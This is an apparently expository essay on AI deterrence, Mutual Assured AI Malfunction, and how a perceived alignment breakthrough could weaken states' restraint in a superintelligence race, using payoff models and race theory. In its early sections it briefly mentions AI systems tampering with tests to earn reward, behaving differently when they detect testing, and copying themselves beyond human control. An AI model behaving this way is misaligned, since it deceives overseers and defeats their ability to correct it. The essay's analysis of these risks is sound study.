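# Perceived AI Alignment Breakthroughs and the Stability of AI Deterrence

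## AI deterrence and the fear of losing control

AI deterrence is the idea that states will hold back from seeking dominance in artificial intelligence because they expect consequences they are unwilling to accept. The idea drew wide attention in 2025, when AI companies were openly planning for systems more capable than people and American politicians were describing the field as a race with China. It borrows its vocabulary from the nuclear age, but a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a warhead, might act against the wishes of the state that built it. A government could therefore hold back out of fear of its own project as well as fear of its enemies.

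That makes restraint depend partly on a technical judgement. A government might one day conclude from a research result that it can control superhuman AI. Such a result is a perceived breakthrough, whether or not the conclusion is correct. The question is what happens to restraint afterwards.

### What the terms mean

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or operators intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems, often by rewarding outputs they like, instead of specifying their goals directly, and the reward only approximates what they want. A coding system that earns reward whenever a program passes its tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare the designers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water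 and then cannot make it stop. They also write that trainers remain largely ignorant of why a system behaves as it does, and that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Leading systems can often recognise when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so a system's good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment than a government may think.

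People fear that if alignment fails, they will lose control of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". One example would be a system that spreads copies of itself across the internet, so that shutting down any one data centre would not stop it. A slower example would be ministries and companies handing decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back. Neither case requires the AI to be malicious. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill even though they have nothing against ants.

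Alignment and control are related but separate. Operators might be able to control a badly aligned system by monitoring it closely and limiting what it can access, at least while it is not much smarter than they are. A government's confidence could therefore come from research on either one.

The worry is greatest for superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system that outdid the best chemists, programmers, generals and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster would not, because it can only play chess.

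The most likely route there, on their account, is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors autonomously instead of assisting human researchers. In their example, a developer starts with one AI that does AI research as well as the best people in the field and runs 10,000 copies of it around the clock. The AI that the copies build then does the next round of research. This matters to strategists because it could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that human supervision would also be thinnest at this stage. The risk of losing control therefore grows along with the potential advantage.

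The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state prevail over all its rivals. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe it as a position in which even nuclear-armed adversaries could not put up significant resistance. A state would have this advantage if it could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher and shoot down any missiles that survived its first strike. Whether AI could ever make this possible is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks rivals could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For deterrence, what governments believe about this advantage matters at least as much as whether it is attainable.

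### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

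According to this argument, a US attempt at an intelligence recursion would threaten China whether or not the United States kept control of the AI. If it kept control, it would have something vastly more powerful than anything China has, and China's survival would depend on American goodwill. If it lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. China's leaders would therefore have reason to disable the project without waiting to learn which outcome they would get. The United States can foresee this, so it does not start the project. The same reasoning applies if the two countries' roles are reversed, or if Russia takes China's place. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the allies of a state attempting a recursion would have good cause for alarm, because they would share the consequences of a loss of control.

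The means of disabling a project range from covert interference to open attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat is practical because leading AI work depends on enormous, conspicuous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. Unlike a state under MAD, which retaliates after an attack, a state under MAIM acts before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

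Critics have sometimes confused two claims here. The first is a prediction that states will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. The second is advice that states should make the arrangement more stable by discussing which activities would provoke a response, agreeing on a ladder of escalation, building ways to verify one another's conduct, and leaving their AI projects open to disruption. This last measure resembles the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear attack.

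### Two fears that could hold a state back

A sprint is an all-out attempt by one state to reach superintelligence before its rivals. Either of two fears could keep a government from sprinting. It might fear that a rushed superintelligence would escape and ruin everyone, including the government itself, or that rivals would wreck the project or start a war over it.

A perceived alignment breakthrough directly reduces a government's fear of losing control of its own system. For example, an American president's advisers might lower their estimate of the chance of losing control from 30 percent to 2 percent (invented numbers) after a run of encouraging results. China's leaders would still face an American monopoly on superintelligence, and by the reasoning behind MAIM, that is enough to make them act even if the United States can control its system. They may also doubt the 2 percent estimate.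 The threat of sabotage would therefore remain after a breakthrough, and deterrence would depend on it more because the president would be less afraid of losing control.

The fear of losing control may not restrain states much in the first place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, and say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether such a system would be aligned. If they are right, an alignment breakthrough would have less fear to remove than people worried about its effects assume. Rendall and colleagues still think the danger is real. They warn that apparent success in aligning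 AI could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if nuclear deterrence will never fail.

Outside observers would also find it hard to tell the two fears apart. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an American government backing down under Chinese threats could say it was slowing for its own safety reasons, to avoid appearing to surrender. Public statements about caution are therefore poor evidence of which fear is motivating a government, and a rival cannot know from them what would make that government less cautious.

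### How much the threat of sabotage could restrain

If the threat of sabotage reliably deterred a sprint, a government's growing confidence that it could control its own AI would matter much less. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has made the most explicit estimate of how likely this deterrence is to work. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, breaks the argument into three claims, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold.

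| Claim | Delaney's credence | Chance that all claims so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | 70% |
| China then acts against US projects and sets them back by at least six months | about 60% | 42% |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | 25% |

In support of the first claim, Delaney cites how quickly a recursion could widen a lead and the likelihood that Chinese intelligence would notice. Against it, he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence, and that nuclear arsenals would be very hard to neutralise. The main reason China might act is that no promise the United States made beforehand could bind it once it had become unchallengeable. The main reasons China might not act are fear of retaliation and the hope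 of catching up by theft. As for Washington, he thinks the American public would much rather avoid a nuclear war than win supremacy, and that China could make a settlement more attractive by slowing its own work. But hawks might prevail, or American leaders might think China was bluffing.

These credences are one analyst's judgements, with no data behind them, and their product is sensitive to small changes in them. Raising each by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15. The 25 percent is Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats, attacks or both slow AI development by at least six months, so it includes worlds in which deterrence fails and sabotage follows. He treats whether such a standoff could last for years as a separate question, and thinks the answer depends on verification, meaning the ways one state can check another's compliance.

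Delaney was more sceptical in an earlier essay with Peter Wildeford. They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work: an unmistakable red line, attacks that the victim can see coming, clear attribution, forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that is nearly certain to succeed, weapons that do not escape their owners, and a shared understanding of all this. They judge that AI deterrence lacks the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and that the other three are uncertain. The lack of a red line is the worst of these problems, because a missile launch is a single event but a country can approach superintelligence by small steps, none of which looks worth a war. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible, since the saboteur would have to fear retaliation. The 2018 American nuclear posture review, for example, left open a nuclear response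 to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, raised a different objection. They argued that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or defied it and was attacked, so it would have no reason to comply. They also thought the arrangement would be dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their case that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and that the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Members of the group have since proposed alternatives based on resilience. One of these, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026),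 would have the United States make its AI industry better able to survive an attack rather than leave it exposed.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025.

- On red lines, they name one, the intelligence recursion, and deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds at all. No adversary has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack, they note, although nobody has published exactly what would trigger a response.
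- They reject the comparison with MAD as the wrong test. Sabotage does its work by stopping the project, so it can deter even when the victim cannot identify the saboteur.
- They accept that misjudgement could lead to war, but blame the race to superintelligence itself, which would create the same danger if nobody had ever proposed MAIM.
- To the RAND point about equal costs, they reply that rivals can aim their threats at the riskiest methods and raise the pressure by degrees, so that a determined state must spend heavily on protection and reveals its intentions by doing so.

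The last reply seems to matter most here, but it is only partly convincing. If rivals demand only that a state refrain from recursion, the state keeps the rest of its AI programme, and complying leaves it better off than being punished. But a government that thinks all the value lies in recursion, and that it can now control the resulting AI, would not see the bargain that way. Rival projects are also hard to observe, which *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) treats as the scheme's weak point.

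It is also unclear whether any country is yet deterred in this way. Mazarr saw no sign that Washington or Beijing was thinking in these terms, and most of the reports he had read described Chinese experts who expected a gradual contest with no looming moment of defeat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, they think leaders might take the kind of risk that the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. The threat of sabotage therefore seems to be a partial and untested restraint, strongest late in the process and weak before then. To the extent that it is weak, any caution governments show must have another source, and an obvious candidate is doubt about whether they can control their own systems.

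As far as the public record shows, no government has believed it could control a superintelligence, so all the evidence about how a government with that belief would act is indirect. Some of it is theoretical or experimental, and comes from strategic arguments, formal models of races, laboratory experiments and war games. The rest comes from real behaviour, including studies of how people respond to safety measures, the history of Cold War weapons programmes, and what AI companies and governments have done as their confidence has changed.

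## How a belief in control could end restraint

Hendrycks and colleagues write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that, without coordination between states, whether they begin an intelligence recursion depends on the probability of losing control of it. No government can observe that probability, so each acts on an estimate. Once a perceived alignment breakthrough lowers the estimate far enough, a sprint starts to look better than waiting, and rivals have to expect one.

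Some AI safety advocates already describe alignment as the way to win the AI race. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued in *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) that the United States cannot truly win until it works out how to make its AI loyally pursue American goals. The group meant this as a case for more safety research, but a government that accepts the argument would take news that researchers had solved alignment to mean that it could now win.

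### The leader's calculation

A small example shows what the argument assumes. Suppose the leading state values restraint at 0, a sprint that ends in a controlled superintelligence at +10, a loss of control at −100, and a sprint that a rival sabotages at −5. These payoffs are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. If c is the state's confidence that it can keep control and s is the chance of sabotage, then:

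value of a sprint = −5s + (1 − s) × [10c − 100(1 − c)]

With a 50 percent chance of sabotage, the sprint is worth −3.0 to a state that is 90 percent confident in control, so the state holds back. At 99 percent confidence the sprint is worth +1.95, so the state goes ahead. The break-even point is about 95 percent confidence.

| Chance of sabotage | Value at 90% confidence | Value at 99% | Value at 100% | Break-even confidence |
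|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | +8.9 | +10.0 | 91% |
| 25% | −2.0 | +5.43 | +6.25 | 92% |
| 50% | −3.0 | +1.95 | +2.5 | 95% |
| 80% | −4.2 | −2.22 | −2.0 | none |

If a state is 90 percent confident of keeping control, the sprint is not worthwhile even if nobody would interfere, so the fear of losing control is enough to hold the state back. At 99 percent confidence, restraint is the better choice only if the chance of sabotage is above 64 percent. If that chance is above two-thirds, no degree of confidence makes the sprint worthwhile. A breakthrough therefore ends restraint only where the threat of sabotage is too weak to deter the state by itself.

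The result also depends on how bad the government thinks a catastrophe would be. If it rates a catastrophe at −1,000 instead of −100, with a 50 percent chance of sabotage, the break-even confidence rises to 99.5 percent, so a 99 percent assurance is not enough. If it rates a catastrophe at −20, it would already have sprinted at 90 percent confidence, for an expected gain of 1.0. The breakthrough changes the decision only for governments between these extremes. Governments rarely say where they fall in this range, although the physicist Arthur Compton named a limit for the risk that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

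The example's most generous assumption is that restraint is worth 0, which supposes that the rival will hold back too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a case where the rival might not. The United States is 90 percent confident that it can control a superintelligence and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance and a loss of control as equally bad, they build, because building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20 percent if they wait. In the example above, if the leader values being dominated at −60, even a 5 percent chance that the rival will win makes restraint worth −3.0, exactly what the sprint is worth at 90 percent confidence. A leader who is frightened enough of the rival may therefore sprint without a breakthrough.

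The example treats the sprint as one decision at one moment, whereas dynamic race models let risk and safety work build up over time.

### Why the rival is not reassured

Suppose the rival also values being dominated at −60 and a loss of control at −100. If it lets the leader proceed, its expected loss is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64 when the leader has a 90 percent chance of keeping control, and 60.4 when that chance is 99 percent. The breakthrough raises the leader's expected value of an undisturbed sprint from −1.0 to +8.9 but reduces the rival's expected loss by less than 6 percent. Delaney considers a misaligned superintelligence no better for China than American dominance. If Chinese leaders regard the two as equally bad, the breakthrough does not reassure them at all.

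Both figures assume that the leader sprints. Before the breakthrough, the rival might have put the chance of a sprint at 10 percent, which gives an overall expected loss of about 6. If it now puts the chance at 60 percent, the expected loss is about 36. So the news is bad for the rival mainly because it makes the leader more likely to sprint.

War and sabotage are costly, so some settlement should leave both governments better off than a fight. The commitment problem described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is a good explanation for why they might not reach one. A bargain that both sides prefer to war can fail because one of them will later have an incentive to break it. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to behave moderately, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. The weakening state can foresee this. In Fearon's account, it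 attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown, not because it expects a later invasion.

His historical example is 1914, when German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because Russian military power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Two states can understand each other, agree entirely about which one is gaining power, and still fight for this reason.

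Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a coming shift in power must be for a declining state to prefer fighting now. Let p be the rising state's present chance of winning a war, Δ the coming increase in that chance, and d the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If the declining state fights now, it gets an expected share of (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, it must later concede whatever its stronger rival could win by force, which leaves it with 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). If the states care enough about the long run, the declining state does better by fighting now whenever Δ(1 − d) > d.

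In Powell's model, if war destroys a tenth of what the two sides are competing for, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the probability of winning is enough to cause one. If war destroys a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. A decisive strategic advantage is about as large a shift as there could be, but a nuclear war would destroy far more than half. The model therefore suggests that a rival would accept subordination rather than deliberately start a nuclear war, but would try less destructive measures, such as a cyberattack on a data centre. It fits AI only loosely, because it assumes that fighting settles the matter for good, and sabotage may only delay a project by a few months. The danger is that such a measure escalates into a far more destructive war.

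The size of the shift is disputed. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether advanced AI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived, and point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could easily disagree about which is ahead.

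If the problem is commitment, the remedy is a promise that will still bind the leader after it has won. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, points out that most rivals would much rather accept a leader's superintelligence than risk nuclear war if the leader could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave other countries alone. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by handing over part of the source of its new strength. Delaney's version would have the United States write into its AI's specification that the system must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule.

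An alignment breakthrough could help here, because a method that makes an AI reliably follow its operators might also make it follow a charter that the operators cannot rewrite. It would help only if the rival could check the charter and the leader were willing to be bound by it, and Delaney doubts that the United States would be willing.

### When the belief is wrong, or the rival does not share it

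The leader acts on its belief, so it makes the same decision whether the belief is true or false. But what each side fears and what happens next differ a good deal between the two cases.

| | The rival shares the belief | The rival doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader can control its AI** | The leader fears sabotage. The rival fears domination. | The leader fears sabotage by a rival it considers misinformed. The rival fears domination and catastrophe. |
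| **The leader cannot control its AI** | Each fears only the other. Neither fears the AI. | The leader fears sabotage and takes the rival's warnings for tactics. The rival fears domination and catastrophe, and is right about the catastrophe. |

The risk of losing control is lowest when both sides correctly believe that AI can be controlled. But Fearon's mechanism also applies most clearly in this case, because both governments agree that the leader is about to become overwhelmingly powerful. The rival may then try to stop the project. It may also copy the method and, no longer afraid of its own AI, start its own sprint.

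If the leader is right that it can control its AI but the rival doubts it, the two could fight over a catastrophe that was never going to happen. The leader would want to prove its claim, but the proof lies inside the systems it most wants to keep secret. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellites can reveal a data centre's capacity but not the algorithms running in it. The leader would also have an incentive to claim control even if it lacked it, so the claim alone should not convince anyone.

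The worst case is probably that both sides share a false belief. Suppose both put the leader's chance of keeping control at 99 percent when the true figure is 90 percent. The leader thinks its sprint is worth +1.95 when it is worth −3.0. The rival may adopt the same flawed method, so its project would repeat the error instead of exposing it. Sabotage could then save both countries, even though the saboteur's only aim was to avoid being dominated.

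If the leader wrongly believes it can control its AI and the rival doubts this, the rival is at least warning of the danger. But the rival would give the same warning if it thought the AI was perfectly safe, because it wants the sprint to stop in either case, so the leader learns very little from it. The threat of sabotage is then the only remaining restraint, and the leader may see that threat as proof that the safety complaint was a pretext.

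### From a trust dilemma to a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. People who think a race is unavoidable usually have this game in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this pro-racing view, which it sets out with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the other side races.

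Katzke and Futerman think the choice between racing and restraint is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. They assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone. Each state wants to race if the other does, but neither wants to race alone, because that still risks war, a loss of control and the collapse of its own political system. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once each state trusts the other enough.

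With their numbers, restraint requires very little trust. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better as long as q is above one in nine (about 11 percent). *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument by the same pair, concludes that the worse the consequences of racing, the more imperfection in verification states can tolerate.

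A belief in control raises the value of racing alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 5 and the others stay the same, a state needs to be 17 percent sure that the other is holding back for restraint to be worthwhile. At 9 it needs to be 50 percent sure, and at 9.9, 91 percent. Above 10 no assurance is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A partial breakthrough could therefore wreck an agreement well before racing became the dominant strategy, because restraint would require more trust than inspectors could provide.

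The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma call for different remedies. Fearon thinks that a pure stag hunt between two states "would seem easily resolved by communication". A prisoner's dilemma is not easily resolved that way, because each side would gain by breaking its word.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that no agreement could hold. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that a lag of a few months might become permanent. Any arms-control equilibrium would be extremely unstable, in his view, because "breakout", a secret dash by one party, would be too easy and too tempting. He notes that the nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would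 not overturn the balance. An agreement to have no superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons, where a small secret programme could give one side a decisive advantage.

*The Manhattan Trap* answers that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide, but concedes in a footnote that distributed training, or algorithms that need much less computing, would make control harder. The dispute is therefore partly technical, but it also depends on how badly each side wants to break out, which confidence in control can affect.

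*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, replies to Aschenbrenner and others with a simple model. Let W be the gain from winning with an aligned AI, D the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the chance that it does. If the other side pauses, building alone is worthwhile only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means q must be below W/(W + D). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because a state whose rival has paused cannot lose.

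The post's model is a good reply to a claim it quotes from the commentator Hunter Ash, that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. That is true only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the crossover is 10 percent. But the post's title overstates the result, because the race is still a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover. With the payoffs of +10 and −100 used earlier, the crossover is 9.1 percent, so cutting the estimated risk from 10 percent to 1 percent turns the race into a prisoner's dilemma. According to the post, the AI company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of AI takeover at 10 percent or more. Someone near the bottom of that range, with roughly these values, would need little reassurance for their estimate to fall below the crossover.

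### Whether war and concentrated power would still hold a state back

An alignment breakthrough removes only one of the three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race avoids a serious risk of great-power war only if rivals do not understand what superintelligence means, cannot see the project, or think they can win the race themselves. None of these conditions depends on whether the leader can control its AI, so the danger of war remains.

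Whether the threat of sabotage restrains the leader depends on how much harm the leader expects from it. Delaney's estimates imply a 42 percent chance of effective Chinese sabotage. At that probability, if the leader would lose only its project (−5), a sprint with 99 percent confidence in control still has an expected value of about +3.1. If sabotage is likely to grow into a limited war (−30), the expected value falls to about −7.4. The fear of war can therefore replace the fear of losing control, but only in a government that expects sabotage to escalate, not in one that thinks its rival is bluffing or would stop at hacking.

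The third danger is that whoever controls a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as foreign armies. Real control makes this worse, because an AI that obeys its operators is much more useful for a coup than one that obeys nobody. This seems a strong reason for a country to hold back, but a weak one for the leaders most likely to order a sprint, since they would hold the power. Legislators, courts, soldiers and the public have reason to object, but they would not know about a secret crash programme.

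Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe slower dangers that would remain even if alignment were solved. Rapid disruption could break one social system after another, and people could gradually hand over decisions to obedient AI systems until nobody was really in charge. These dangers are good reasons not to race, but they are less likely to stop a government that thinks it is months from victory, because no single decision would cause them.

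The leader's two beliefs are also in tension. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if capabilities advanced very quickly, since otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene, and control methods are most likely to fail during such a rapid advance. If progress is slow enough for control to be easy, winning is probably worth less. In the worked example, if winning is worth +3 instead of +10, a sprint with a 50 percent chance of sabotage has a negative expected payoff even if the leader is fully confident of control. So a rational leader would sprint only if it believed it could control an AI through explosive growth, which is a much stronger claim than that it can control its current AI.

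### Two reasons to doubt the argument

Whether a real breakthrough in control reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on what the leader would have done without it. If the chance of sabotage is still 50 percent, raising the true chance of control from 90 to 99 percent cuts a sprint's risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. That is a tenfold reduction for a leader that would have sprinted anyway. For a leader that sprints only because of the breakthrough, the risk rises from zero to 0.5 percent.

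Suppose the leader is certain to sprint after the breakthrough. A real breakthrough reduces the total risk as long as the chance of a sprint without it was above 10 percent. If the breakthrough is equally likely to be real or illusory, the sprint carries a 2.75 percent risk, so the news reduces the total risk only if the chance of a sprint without it was above 55 percent. An illusory breakthrough never reduces the risk. These calculations leave out war and domination, but they suggest that even a somewhat doubtful alignment result would be welcome in a world already committed to racing, and that there is more reason to be wary of one in a cautious world.

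The rival might also be easier to reassure than with the earlier numbers. If it values domination at −10 instead of −60, its expected loss falls from 19 to 10.9 as confidence in control rises from 90 to 99 percent. A small neutral country might find an American victory that bearable, but it is hard to believe that the Chinese Communist Party would.

The other doubt, captured by the slogan "Better dead than Red", is that fear of losing control may never have held states back. *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes this view of any winner-takes-all race, on the grounds that governments see a loss of sovereignty as worse than a shared catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues, however, say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That could reflect fear of the technology, but it could equally reflect doubt that superintelligence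 is near. If the reason is doubt, a breakthrough would have no fear to remove, though the announcement might convince the government that the technology is closer than it had thought.

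## What formal race models say about safety progress

A real race, unlike the sprint in the payoff example, would be a series of decisions made while risk built up and safety research advanced. Most of the models that economists and political scientists have built of such races support the worry that a result which makes AI look less dangerous leads competitors to race harder. But they also show that this worry is too simple, because an alignment result can both make pushing ahead less dangerous and speed up later safety research, and these two effects usually change the incentive to race in opposite directions.

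The payoffs and probabilities in these models are assumptions, so the models are useful for showing the direction of an effect and what it depends on, but much less useful for estimating its size.

### When cutting corners wins the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precaution therefore slows a team down, which is a simple form of the safety-performance tradeoff. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

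A Nash equilibrium of the race is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows how capable anyone is. If one of n teams cuts its precaution slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a precaution level of s = μ/(en). With two teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if μ is 1 and 25 percent if μ is 1.5. So a race becomes safer when cutting precautions gives a smaller advantage, and this holds in every version of the model.

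An alignment breakthrough might instead make a disaster less likely at any given level of precaution. In the safer case, where μ is 1.5, suppose a genuine result halves the chance of disaster whatever precautions a team takes. Cutting corners now adds half as much risk, and winning is worth more because success is more likely. Each team gains by cutting further at every level of s, so both end up taking no precautions, and the chance of disaster rises from 25 percent to 50 percent. This is an extreme case of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a protective measure makes an activity feel safer.

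In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a similar reversal between states. Two states compete for a decisive strategic advantage by deploying a new technology. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker, safer version, or wait and learn more. In one example with low enmity, the weaker version carries a 5 percent chance of disaster. If the chance of disaster from the most powerful version is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one of them is ahead, and both deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If that chance is below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version at once.

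Applying the model's rules gives an overall chance of disaster of about 4 percent when the powerful version has a 21 percent risk, and about 17 percent when researchers reduce that risk to 16 percent. Stafford and colleagues consider only the least risky equilibrium, so these figures are a best case.

When enmity is greater, states want to win badly enough to deploy their most powerful versions even at high risk, so making those versions safer is more likely to reduce the total danger. Safety progress therefore helps most where competitors are already reckless, as the sprint calculation also suggested, and is most dangerous where they are holding back. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large. They also find that a laggard can be more dangerous than a competitor that has caught up, if enmity is high and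 the laggard's inferior technology has a decent chance of working. A breakthrough that put one state clearly ahead might create such a laggard.

Better information about capabilities has no consistent effect on safety. With two hostile teams and μ at 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 25 percent chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities, 50 percent if each knows its own, and 52 percent if each knows everyone's. They assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. They call a race decisive when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. They find that, unless the race is very decisive, the risk is lower when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because some states learn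 that they are too far apart to be worth racing. States that learn they are nearly level cut corners on safety drastically. News of a breakthrough could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on the gap it revealed.

### A safety threshold that moves

In the models above, safety is mostly something that a competitor gives up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, add safety research that advances at its own rate. This makes it possible to study pacing, which means advancing AI no faster than safety work can keep up. Their model has two firms and four ingredients:

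- **Capability.** Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The more capable firm sets the frontier.
- **Safety.** A threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- **Hazard.** The hazard is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. It is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold it is λ0, plus an amount that may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
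- **Profit.** A firm's profit is e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability). Its own progress raises profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally.

One analysis of a race between two firms compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

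In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ0. Suppose the firms are tied exactly at the threshold, set each firm's current profit to 1, and let r be their discount rate.

If both pace, capability grows at speed g, so profit grows at g(α − β), and there is no hazard:

value of joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profit grows at the faster rate α − β, but the chance of surviving to enjoy it shrinks at rate λ0:

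value of joint racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ0)

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than the other one. The discount rate cancels, which leaves:

λ0 ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the danger that the two firms avoid by slowing down together, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. This condition compares two outcomes that the firms would have to reach jointly. It does not show whether either outcome would hold when each firm acts for itself, which Fudenberg and Koh determine with two cutoffs.

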